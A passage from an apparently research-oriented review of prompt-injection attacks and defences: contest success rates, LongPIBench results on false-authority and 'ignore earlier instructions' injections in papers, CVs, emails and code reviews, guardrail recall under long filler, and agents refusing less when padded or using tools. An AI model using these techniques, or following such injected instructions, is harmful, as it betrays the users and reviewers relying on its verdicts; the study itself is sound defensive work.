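The organisers also sorted attempts by strategy. Repeating an instruction several times to dominate the model's attention succeeded in 3.5% of attempts, barely above the contest average. The most successful strategy, adding fake reasoning, succeeded in 4.3%. These differences are only a rough guide because participants chose their own strategies and targets, but they don't suggest that repetition made an attack much stronger.

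### From one attempt to many

An attacker can raise a low chance of success by trying again. By the earlier formula, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For Opus 4.5, p is 0.5%, so the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, and the chance of at least one success is about 39%. The table applies the formula to three success rates from the 2026 contest.

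| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An attacker would need 139 attempts for an even chance of success against Opus 4.5 and eight against Gemini. This difference matters a lot if the attacker gets 20 attempts, but hardly at all if they get 10,000.

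Real attempts aren't independent, because some targets are harder than others and attackers can learn from each failure. VentureBeat gives an example from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level after about eight.

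Differences between scenarios can explain this. If scenario i has its own success rate pᵢ, the expected share of scenarios broken after k attempts is

1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Suppose attacks always fail in one scenario out of five and succeed 22% of the time in the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is about 18%, but repeated attempts can't break more than 80% of the scenarios. A developer who knew only the single-attempt rate would overestimate the danger of repeated attacks in the resistant scenarios.

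Learning has the opposite effect, because attackers can reuse what works. In LLMail-Inject, teams that beat the LLM judge had failed about 500 times on average, but a working structure often transferred to other levels. One winning team had a language model reword its attack, and one in every 10 to 15 versions succeeded. In the 2026 contest, at least half of the attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked again when the organisers replayed them on the same model. The 0.5% average for Opus 4.5 therefore greatly understates the chance of success for an attacker who has a copy of one of these attacks.

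### Developers' figures with and without safeguards

Safeguards outside the model lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages would fit a test of 14 scenarios in which attacks succeeded in 11 without the safeguards and eight with them, so the difference may depend on only a few cases. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without the extra safeguards.

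The later tests of Claude Fable 5.1 also showed large differences between scenarios, and its safeguards stopped every attack in the browser tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on all its published injection tests, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. All these figures predate Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

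### Limits on attempts

A developer can change the odds without making the model any more resistant. With a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, a limit of ten attempts keeps the attacker's total chance below 5%. Detection can work in a similar way. Suppose the system notices a failed attempt with probability d and then blocks the attacker for good. With no other limit on attempts, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

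p / (p + d(1 − p))

If p is 0.5% and d is 5%, this comes to about 9%. A detector that misses 19 out of 20 failed attempts would therefore protect about as well as a limit of 19 attempts. But in LLMail-Inject, entrants could submit again after a detector caught them, so its results apply to attackers who risk nothing by failing.

Blocking people after one alarm would also block honest users. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary emails, as the LLM judge did on the Enron messages, someone who sends 20 has about a 64% chance of being flagged at least once. An attacker can get around a limit by switching to a new address after each block or by practising on a private copy of the assistant.

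## LongPIBench: short injections in long documents

Models also read whole research papers, job applications and code changes, where an attacker's text may be only a sentence or two. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested short injections in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens and concluded that defences which work on short inputs largely fail on long ones. The attacks clearly worked, but the evidence that document length was the reason is much weaker.

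### Four kinds of document

The four tasks ask a model to rate a research paper from 1 to 9, decide whether a CV meets a job description, summarise an email thread and draft a reply, and approve or reject a code change. The attacker wants, respectively, a rating of 8 or 9, a verdict of "qualified", a link in the summary, and an approval. For each task, GPT-5 wrote 100 synthetic documents in stages. Liu and colleagues also used real documents, including Enron emails and 100 papers rejected by the machine learning conference ICLR.

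The injections were much shorter than the documents. Those for papers ranged from 11 to about 130 words, so even the longest was less than 2% of the length of a 10,000-token paper. This longest injection posed as an announcement from the conference's chairs that they had accepted the paper and required a matching rating. A "combined" attack joined a fake completed reply with an instruction to ignore earlier instructions.

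The table gives success rates on synthetic documents, in percent. The columns without an attack show how often the model gave the attacker's preferred result anyway.

| Task | GPT-4.1, no attack | Combined attack | False authority | Llama 3.1 8B, no attack | Combined attack | False authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1 | 60 | 79 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| CVs | 5 | 29 | 98 | 7 | 100 | 100 |
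| Emails | 0 | 2 | 68 | 0 | 25 | 70 |
| Code changes | 27 | 41 | 86 | 13 | 33 | 87 |

The false claim of authority did at least as well as the combined attack on all eight main models. Averaged over the four tasks, it succeeded 83% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 61% against the newer GPT-5.6. Without an attack, GPT-5.6 gave the attacker's result 8% of the time. Running GCG, a compute-heavy search, separately on each document added little, raising success against Llama 3.1 8B to 81% for emails and 92% for code changes.

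GPT-5.6 resisted almost all injections in another study, *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which put a fixed template into files, web pages and messages that agents read during longer jobs. The template succeeded at most 0.6% of the time in each of three settings. Those attacks were mostly meant to cause harmful actions, such as transferring money or deleting a system file, whereas LongPIBench's are mostly meant to get a more favourable verdict from a model that has to give one anyway. The false claim also supplies reasons, such as awards the paper has supposedly won, so a model might raise its rating because it believes them.

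### Defences on the same documents

Liu and colleagues next tested defences against the false claim of authority, using Llama 3.1 8B. Three of the defences were prompt text: a written warning, delimiters and sandwiching. SecInfer has the model generate several answers by different lines of reasoning. After a detector reports an injection, PromptLocate deletes the passage it identifies as injected. MetaSecAlign 8B is the Llama 3.1 8B version of Meta SecAlign, described earlier. The table gives success rates on synthetic documents, in percent.

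| Defence | Papers | CVs | Emails | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Written warning | 100 | 100 | 98 | 93 |
| Delimiters | 100 | 100 | 90 | 93 |
| Sandwiching | 100 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| SecInfer | 100 | 100 | 83 | 79 |
| PromptLocate | 56 | 32 | 45 | 47 |
| MetaSecAlign 8B | 100 | 100 | 40 | 71 |

With each of the three prompt defences, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task. Sandwiching had already failed against adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but here a fixed text was enough to defeat it.

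The first row doesn't match the earlier results for Llama 3.1 8B, which were 70% for emails and 87% for code changes. It matches those for Qwen3-8B on all four tasks, so some of the defence figures may come from that model too. The results for papers and CVs are more reliable, because the attack succeeded every time against both undefended models.

The prompt defences did no better on real documents. Without a defence, however, the attack on the ordinary model succeeded only 42% of the time on real CVs, compared with 100% on synthetic ones. MetaSecAlign, the model with extra training, was much easier to attack than the ordinary one, as the attack succeeded on every real CV.

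Separate detectors either missed many injections or raised too many false alarms. On synthetic documents, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed at most 5% of the injections but wrongly flagged 41% to 95% of clean documents. The earlier Prompt Guard wrongly flagged at most 4% of them but missed 37% to 98% of the injections.

Splitting each document into segments and checking them separately didn't solve this, because smaller segments helped the detectors find injections but also caused more false alarms. If errors were independent, the earlier formula for repeated attempts implies that a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean segments would flag 18% of clean documents with 20 segments and 63% of those with 100. Longer documents are therefore harder for this kind of defence to handle, regardless of how their length affects the model reading them.

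### Where in the document the injection goes

In LongPIBench's code changes, injections placed in the first line succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 85% in the middle and 87% in the last line. Liu and colleagues suggest that harmless instructions are less likely to override an injection that comes after them. But injections in the last line did only slightly better than those in the middle.

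Other researchers have found different patterns. Guo, Liu and colleagues put the same text at the start, middle and end of whatever their agents read. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) tested two versions of an injection in README files, the introductory notes in a code repository. One was a plain instruction, and the other imitated the special markers of a chat. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), attackers tried to plant false memories in assistants by putting an injection before a document, at three points inside it, or after it, while a spotlighting defence was in place.

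The table gives success rates in percent. For README files, it shows how often the agent complied.

| Test | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongPIBench, papers | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| LongPIBench, emails | 62 | 71 | 70 |
| LongPIBench, code changes | 53 | 85 | 87 |
| Coding agent, GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| Office workflow agent, GPT-5.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Tool-using agent, GPT-4o | 39.5 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
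| README files, plain instruction | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| README files, imitation chat markers | 6 | 7 | 20 |
| False memories, Kimi-K2.6 | 6 | 58 | 3 |
| False memories, GPT-5.5 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

Injections at the end of the document worked best in some tests and worst in others. For README files, the effect of placing them there depended on how the instruction looked. The researchers suggest that by the end of the file, an agent has read enough to treat a plain instruction as part of the documentation. Imitation chat markers may counteract this by making the instruction look like a new message. For false memories, Kimi-K2.6 was vulnerable almost only when the injection was inside the document, perhaps because text added at the beginning or end stood out.

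Moving an injection also changes what surrounds it. In LongPIBench, the "middle" of an email was inside its attachment, and the "end" of a CV was a footnote. The type of file can matter more than the injection's position in it. GPT-5.4 followed an instruction in a README or to-do file 2.6 times as often, on average, as the same instruction in a code or data file.

### Two problems with the evidence on length

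Liu and colleagues support their claim about length partly by comparing LongPIBench with three older benchmarks that use shorter inputs. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded at most 1% of the time on the older benchmarks and 78% of the time on LongPIBench. Liu and colleagues say they compared the benchmarks under the same combined attack, but for every defence, the LongPIBench figure equals the four-task average for the attack that falsely claims authority. For example, that attack's success rates against MetaSecAlign were 100%, 100%, 40% and 71%, which average 77.75%.

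The comparison therefore seems to change the attack as well as the length, and the tasks differ too. In the main results, the combined attack succeeded against undefended Llama 3.1 8B about 65% of the time on average. The reported rates without a defence on the three older benchmarks were 67%, 61% and 28%. When the attack is the same, the long documents no longer look much more dangerous than the short ones in two of those benchmarks.

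The other evidence comes from a test that varies the amount of text from each paper but keeps the model, attack and system prompt the same. The table gives the published success rates, in percent.

| Text in the prompt | No defence | Warning | Delimiters | Sandwiching | SecInfer | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92 | 93 | 91 | 90 | 92 | 13 | 0 |
| Abstract and two sections | 93 | 90 | 91 | 93 | 93 | 19 | 2 |
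| Full paper | 98 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 91 | 45 | 78 |

The prompt defences had almost no effect even when the model read only an abstract, so document length can't explain their failure.

The results for MetaSecAlign are weaker evidence than they look, because the last row has the same problem as the comparison between benchmarks. The test is supposed to use only papers, but all seven figures in that row equal averages over papers, CVs, emails and code changes. In the main defence results, attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded on 100% of full papers. Using that figure would make the rise larger, from 0% to 100%, so the error doesn't count against an effect of length. But it leaves the published test without a full-paper measurement clearly made under the same conditions as the other two rows. Between those two rows, whose conditions do seem to match, the attack success rate for MetaSecAlign rose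 by only two percentage points.

The injection's position may have changed along with the document's length. An injection in an abstract alone has little text on either side, while the main results for full documents are identical to those for injections at the end. Liu and colleagues mention position and dilution as possible causes, and say that distinguishing them would require looking at the model's attention or internal representations.

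Related training held up better on long documents in another test. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested SecAlign++, the training method behind MetaSecAlign. The combined attack succeeded 0% to 11% of the time on five long-document tasks and 37% of the time on a sixth, summarising several news articles. SecAlign++ did worse on short texts when the injection gave a false answer to the user's question, with 58% of these attacks succeeding.

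LongPIBench's injections also closely resemble the user's task, because both are about the verdict. This may partly explain why MetaSecAlign failed, but it can't be the whole reason, since the same kind of request never worked when the model read only an abstract.

Attacks in long documents can fail even against undefended models. In *PISanitizer*, Geng and colleagues put the combined attack at random positions in documents from a benchmark with inputs of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded between 27% and 97% of the time, depending on the task. On four of the same tasks, it succeeded at most 13% of the time against GPT-5.

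### The same questions with short and long passages

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, ran a better controlled test of length. They started with questions about short passages, typically 100 to 300 words long. For each passage, GPT-5.4-mini kept the sentence containing the answer and wrote long background text before and after it, without giving the answer away. This produced 694 questions, each with a short and a long version of the passage. The long versions averaged 4,032 words. They ran the same defences on both versions, using three models and five static attacks.

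To see whether length weakens a defence, one can calculate its benefit at each length:

benefit = attack success without the defence − attack success with it

The table gives this benefit in percentage points, averaged over the five attacks. A negative number means the attacks did better with the defence than without it.

| Defence | Llama 3.2 3B, short | Long | Llama 3.1 70B, short | Long | Qwen3 30B, short | Long |
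|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder not to follow instructions in the data | −3 | 2 | 27 | −6 | 6 | 2 |
| Warning about malicious content | 1 | 0 | 19 | −5 | 12 | 14 |
| Delimiters | 13 | 26 | 14 | 18 | 15 | 21 |
| Sandwiching | 26 | 35 | 41 | 50 | 44 | 46 |

On Llama 3.1 70B, the reminder and the warning helped with short passages but not with long ones. With the reminder, attack success rose from 43% in short passages to 81% in long ones, while without a defence it rose only from 70% to 76%. Phan and colleagues attribute this to dilution. But on the other two models, the benefit of these two defences changed little with length, and on all three models, delimiters and sandwiching helped at least as much in long passages as in short ones. The evidence that prompt defences stop helping in long passages therefore comes from two defences on one model.

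The difference between the reminder and sandwiching on Llama 3.1 70B may come from their positions. The reminder comes before the passage, so a longer passage moves it further from the model's answer, while sandwiching repeats the question after the passage. This explanation would match the earlier padding test, but it doesn't explain why the warning kept its benefit on Qwen3.

Some of the apparent gains may also reflect the model getting worse at its task. With delimiters, attack success against Llama 3.2 3B fell from 74% in short passages to 62% in long ones, but the share of questions it answered correctly also fell, from 30% to 20%.

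Sandwiching did help less in long passages than in short ones against a stronger attack. Phan and colleagues designed this attack to get past their own defence, which keeps only the parts of a passage most relevant to the question. The attack placed two injections, both on the passage's topic, at opposite ends of the passage. Against Llama 3.1 70B with sandwiching, it succeeded 16% of the time in short passages and 40% in long ones. Without a defence, the rates were 90% and 99%, so the benefit of sandwiching fell from 74 to 59 percentage points. Longer passages also put more text between the two injections, so even this test does not isolate the effect of length.

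The same attack succeeded against the researchers' own defence 5% of the time in short passages and 23% in long ones. Their filter keeps 40 pieces of a long passage but five of a short one, which may give an injection more chances to get through.

### File length in coding repositories

Guo, Liu and colleagues compared the original lengths of 15 files already in their coding repositories with the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 when each file contained the injection. Longer files had slightly lower success rates, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (Spearman's ρ = −0.34, p = 0.22).

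Fifteen files are too few to show that length has no effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.73 to 0.21, which includes a strong negative relationship and a weak positive one. A strong tendency for longer files to help the attacker is therefore unlikely, at least in this set. The researchers didn't change the length of any file, so differences between types of file could also hide an effect. They also didn't compare the agent with and without a defence, so the result provides little evidence about whether length weakens defensive text.

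In the same study, attacks on coding agents succeeded less often when the user's job was longer. The success rate was 23.8% for single tasks, 12.2% for jobs combining two or three tasks, and 10.7% for jobs combining four or five. The longer jobs also involved different work, so this isn't a clean test of length either.

### A design that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would extend the paired design in *MINE*. Researchers would prepare each document at several lengths, perhaps from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, and keep the information needed for the user's task in every version. They would need more than two lengths because attack success may not consistently rise or fall as documents get longer. *Divide and Inject* (2026) tested attacks that included between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens of the attacker's own filler. Average success was highest at 8,000 tokens, and the pattern differed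 between environments and goals.

The researchers would also have to change length and distance separately. They could keep an injection 500 tokens from the end and add harmless text before it, which lengthens the document without moving the attack away from the model's answer. In a second version, they could add the same amount of text after the injection. They could run both versions with no defence, with defensive text before the document, and with the same defensive text after it. This would show whether the defence's position matters.

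The attack should succeed about half the time on short documents when there is no defence. LongPIBench recorded a 92% success rate on abstracts, which leaves little room for the rate to rise on longer documents if they make an undefended model more vulnerable. An adaptive attacker should get the same number of queries at every document length, so that a higher success rate doesn't just reflect more searching.

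The sample would also need to be larger than LongPIBench's 100 documents per task. At that size, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A change in a defence's benefit combines four such rates, so its margin could be about 20 points if the rates were independent. With 694 documents, that margin would fall to about 7 points. Using the same documents at every length should usually reduce it further.

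Finally, the researchers should measure how well the model does the user's task at each length, both with and without an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports that injections in web pages succeeded 3.9% of the time when models received plain text and 0.2% of the time when they received raw page responses. In many cases, the model had failed to produce a usable answer to the longer input, as Phi-3 may have done in LLMail-Inject.

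## Experiments on what longer contexts do to safety judgments

People who expect defensive text to fail in long contexts usually blame dilution, meaning that a passage has less influence as its share of the context shrinks. The experiments on long documents didn't settle whether this happens. Other researchers have tested it more directly by padding the input and measuring how a model's safety judgments change.

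### How much attention a preamble can lose

Suppose a context contains a safety preamble of m tokens and N other tokens, and each preamble token scores a points higher than the others. By the softmax formula for attention weights, the preamble's share of the attention is

m eᵃ / (m eᵃ + N)

The table gives this share for a preamble of 200 tokens.

| Other tokens | No score advantage | 3-point advantage | 5-point advantage |
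|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 67% | 94% |
| 20,000 | 1.0% | 17% | 60% |
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

With a 5-point advantage, the preamble keeps most of the attention at 20,000 tokens but only 13% at 200,000. To keep its share constant, the advantage would have to rise by about 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in N. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument for a single relevant token, whose advantage must grow with the logarithm of N. An ordinary transformer can't increase the advantage indefinitely. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that a finite vocabulary limits the scores, so every token's weight eventually shrinks towards zero. The proof doesn't establish whether this matters at 10,000 tokens or ten million.

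Some attention designs avoid dilution. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens exactly zero weight, so adding more of them need not change the output. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes document-retrieval failures in million-token contexts to dilution and tests multiplying the attention scores by a factor proportional to log N.

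Even with ordinary softmax, losing attention doesn't always change the result. An attention layer outputs a weighted average of information from the tokens. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that the layer can discard the filler's contribution to this average, and a later step can scale the remainder back up. The calculation therefore shows how dilution could weaken a preamble, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

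### Guardrail models and hidden unsafe passages

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested dilution on 15 guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. The 15 include two Qwen models counted twice, once in a strict setting and once in a loose one. They placed an unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. As a control, they filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe passage, which made the text longer without diluting it.

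The table gives recall, the percentage of unsafe texts that the guardrails flagged. A dash means the paper gives no average word count for that length.

| Test | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, harmless filler | 76.0 | – | 25.1 |
| Average, passage repeated | 85.4 | – | 67.5 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, filler | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B, filler | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
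| LlamaGuard3-8B, filler | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| WildGuard-7B, filler | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 |

Harmless filler lowered the guardrails' recall by about 51 points, and repetition lowered it by 18, so roughly two thirds of the loss seems to come from dilution. This split is only approximate because repeating a passage also gives a guardrail many chances to detect it, including at the beginning and end of the text, where detection was generally best.

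Recall of safe texts fell by only 1.3 points on average, so the filler mostly pushed the guardrails towards answering "safe". Some failures were instead due to unusable output, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. WildGuard produced such output 40% of the time at the greatest length. The models also differed widely. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost only 15 points, so a guardrail doesn't have to collapse on long inputs.

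With real conversations, computer code or Chinese text as filler instead of Wikipedia text, average recall for six of the guardrails still fell by 33 to 41 points. Filler on the same topic as the unsafe passage lowered recall slightly less than random filler did.

### Measuring and changing the attention

Chen, Wu and Hu then measured how much attention the last input token, where the model makes its decision, gives to the unsafe passage in the same six guardrails. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, this attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The share of the text taken up by a fixed-length passage fell by a factor of 128, so the models evidently gave the passage much higher attention scores than the filler.

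The gap between the models' scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank, and several models' scores moved into the "safe" range. When the researchers repeated the unsafe passage instead of adding filler, attention to it rose with length and the scores did not generally shift towards "safe". In the filler tests, attention, scores and recall were still correlated after the researchers controlled for length (partial correlations of 0.56 to 0.83). They describe this only as consistent with a causal chain, because another variable could explain it.

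Two interventions on texts of 8,192 words or more provide more direct evidence. Hiding the filler from the model raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%, while hiding the unsafe passage and keeping an equal amount of filler lowered it to 24.0%. The remaining detections were presumably false alarms, because the visible text contained nothing harmful. Shortening the text therefore helps only if the unsafe passage stays in it.

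The other intervention adjusted attention heads, which calculate attention separately and in parallel within each layer. In each guardrail, 5% of the heads accounted for between 28% and 52% of the attention to the unsafe passage. Chen, Wu and Hu selected the 5% that most consistently favoured the passage over the filler and multiplied their attention to it by eight. Recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

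Attention in these heads therefore influences the decision, but boosting it recovered much less than removing the filler did. Mu and colleagues similarly saw little improvement when they raised the attention on system prompts. Filler probably does more than draw attention away when the model decides, and may also change how the model processes the passage in earlier layers.

### Checking long texts in pieces

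A developer can undo the dilution by splitting a text into segments, checking each one and flagging the whole text if any segment fails. With segment sizes chosen for each text length, this method raised the six guardrails' average F1 score, which balances recall against false alarms, from 64.9 to 82.0 out of 100. At 32,768 words, the score rose from about 40 to 79.

The gain came with a rise in false alarms, from 16.9% to 29.4% of safe texts. On the longest texts, 64-word segments produced false alarms on 75.5% of safe texts, compared with 34.9% for 512-word segments. Checking segments also nearly tripled the number of tokens the guardrails had to process at that length.

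In another test, the method caught all 320 many-shot jailbreaks, up from 74%. These are easier to catch than a single hidden passage, because the harmful examples run through the whole prompt and almost any segment will contain some. The test included no harmless prompts, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

Chen, Wu and Hu also tried focusing the selected heads more sharply on their highest-scoring tokens. This raised the F1 score to 76.4, with false alarms on 21.9% of safe texts. It took less computation than checking segments, but it requires access to the model's internals.

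Guardrail models are classifiers, so these results may not carry over to assistants. A guardrail has to find an unsafe passage among other text, whereas an assistant usually receives a harmful request as its task. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested assistant models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families on a task similar to a guardrail's, identifying harmful sentences in prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens. Recall again fell with length, and the models generally found harmful sentences more reliably at the beginning of the prompt. But an assistant that misses a harmful sentence when asked to look for one might still refuse to act on it.

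### Refusals in padded contexts

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured refusals directly by adding between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents to carry out with simulated tools. They used the easiest versions of the tasks, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, to keep them within the models' abilities.

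Padding the context with random tokens after the task raised refusal rates in some models and lowered them in others. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. Its rate fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but halved according to the main text, which would leave it near 40%. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less with moderate padding, then more as it approached the limit of its context window. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high up to 150,000 tokens, where its tests stopped.

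Fewer refusals didn't necessarily make an agent more dangerous. Grok's score on harmless versions of the tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, and its ability to complete harmful ones also collapsed. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the model's extra refusals. A model that has lost track of its task may decline to continue, which would raise its refusal rate just as a sound safety judgment would.

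Some agents called tools before they refused. These late refusals were uncommon overall but made up a larger share of Grok's refusals in longer contexts. An agent that gathers information or sends a message before refusing may already have caused harm.

If longer contexts simply diluted safety training, refusals would fall, so dilution can't explain the results for all four models. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about preambles, because it didn't compare contexts with and without defensive text, and random tokens look nothing like the tool outputs that fill an agent's context in practice. The companies serving the models may also have applied their own filters.

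### Restating the request

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) added more realistic material to the context. They gave 11 multimodal models, which process images and text, harmful requests about pictures. In one example, the picture shows a pickpocket at work and the user asks how to do the same. The models answered either directly or as agents that could zoom in, label objects, read text in the image or run code.

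Every model refused less often when it had tools. On average across all the models and three benchmarks, the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose from 32% to 38%. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 14.6% to 16.8%, and for Claude Opus 4.7 from 20.8% to 25.5%. Shorter instructions made little difference to the effect.

Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool outputs dilute the harmful intent of the original request. They found that among requests a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when the agent called no tools and became more common with each additional call. This is weak evidence because the agents chose how many tools to call. A model that recognises a harmful request at once can refuse without calling a tool to zoom in on the picture, so a decision to comply could cause the tool calls rather than result from them.

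Their other test avoids that problem by changing the context. After an agent had used tools and written its answer, they discarded the answer, gave the model the original question and image again, and asked for a new answer with tools switched off. The added message contained no safety warning. Refusal failures fell for every model, by 7.6% on average. If that is a relative reduction, it amounts to about three percentage points, or half the increase that tools had caused.

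This is good evidence that a request can lose influence as an agent works and regain some of it when repeated. It doesn't show that dilution was the cause, because the new message also came last and gave the model a second attempt without tools. Asking for a second answer without repeating the question and image would have separated these effects.

Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with one that returned the original picture unchanged, and the failure rate stayed at about 34%, which suggests that repeating the image wasn't enough. If other content dilutes an image's influence, showing the image again should have helped. The wording of the question, its position at the end or the second attempt may have mattered more.

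The researchers also propose that tool outputs distract models from safety. They compared a model's refusals of requests that it refused both with and without tools. With tools, 52% of the refusals opened by describing the image, compared with about 19% without. Restating the question could also counteract such a distraction, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

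### Why dilution doesn't protect against short injections

If added text dilutes a preamble, it should also dilute an injected instruction, which is usually much shorter. Suppose the preamble has m₁ tokens with a score advantage of a₁, and the injection has m₂ tokens with an advantage of a₂. The ratio of their shares of the attention is

(m₁/m₂) × e^(a₁ − a₂)

The ratio of the preamble's attention to the injection's doesn't depend on N, the number of other tokens. For example, suppose a 200-token preamble scores 3 points and a 20-token injection scores 5. Among 2,000 other tokens, the preamble gets 45% of the attention and the injection 33%. Among 200,000, they get 1.9% and 1.4%. The preamble gets 1.35 times as much attention in both cases. Neutral text can shift the balance towards the injection only if it changes the difference between their scores, or if the model needs a larger share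 of attention to follow one than the other.

The same reasoning applies to an injection that competes with a user's question. The two may have lost attention at about the same rate in longer passages, which would fit the small changes Phan and colleagues found in undefended models. Average attack success rose slightly on Llama 3.1 70B, as described earlier. From short passages to long ones, it went from 87.2% to 87.4% on Llama 3.2 3B and from 76.5% to 73.5% on Qwen3 30B.

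Short injections can work partly because commands stand out. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that certain attention heads shifted their attention from the original instruction to the injected one during an attack, and that the original instruction lost more attention in more successful attacks. They tested short inputs on models of at most 9 billion parameters. Wording matters in newer models too. *Hidden in Memory* reports that attempts to plant a false memory in GPT-5.4 succeeded 97.5% of the time when they explicitly asked the model to save it and 8.3% of the time when the wording was indirect.

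The salience of commands explains why 20 tokens can outweigh 200, but not why a defence would weaken as a document grows. A preamble also consists of commands, and a fixed difference in salience gives the same ratio at every length.

Specialised heads could make dilution matter less for both the preamble and the injection. If the heads that respond to instructions largely ignore ordinary prose, thousands of words of it will take little attention from either. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence that such heads affect injections. The researchers left a model's weights unchanged and trained only gates that each scale one head's attention to one kind of text, such as trusted or untrusted. Reducing a head's weight on an injection to a tenth has the same effect as adding ten times as much other text, except that the developer's instructions don't also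 lose attention.

The most successful of several trained attackers got past the undefended GPT-OSS-20B 97% of the time and past the gated version 10% of the time. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 99% and 1%. Most gates turned attention away from untrusted text, but some increased it. With only the gates that increased it, GPT-OSS-20B reported injections in emails 28% of the time, up from 11%, so some heads may help a model recognise an attack. The experiments support the idea that specialised heads are part of the mechanism, but they compare defences, not document lengths. No result yet shows that these heads preserve an injection's influence while a preamble's influence fades.

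Attention measurements alone can't settle the question either. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), a study of injections against automatic grading, compared three defensive instructions and found that those receiving more attention weren't reliably better at suppressing the attack. By altering a model's internal activations, *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) found that a part of the prompt with only 6 to 8% of the relevant attention had most of the causal effect.

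Recency is the best-supported explanation for why length might hurt a preamble more than an injection. A longer document puts a preamble further from the model's answer. If distance lowers the preamble's score, the ratio in the formula changes as the document grows, which would fit the padding test in *Constitutional adapters*. Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding generally reduced two agents' performance on harmful tasks faster when it came between the task and the agent's work than when it came before the task. In *MINE*, long passages weakened the reminder and the warning on Llama 3.1 70B but did not weaken sandwiching, which also fits this explanation.

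Recency doesn't always help the attacker, because an injection near the start of a long document is almost as far from the answer as the preamble is. Such injections can still work, as Liu and colleagues found with code changes. So recency may explain why some preambles weaken as the context grows, but the salience of commands better explains why a short injection can succeed even when it is far from the answer.

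## What defensive text costs in long agent runs

If a rule has less effect the further it is from the model's answer, a developer can repeat it after every tool result. But an agent may call its model dozens of times in one run, and each call processes the earlier text again. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the model retains no information between requests, so the program resends the system prompt, every earlier message and every tool result each time, with the new material at the end.

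### The token bill for one run

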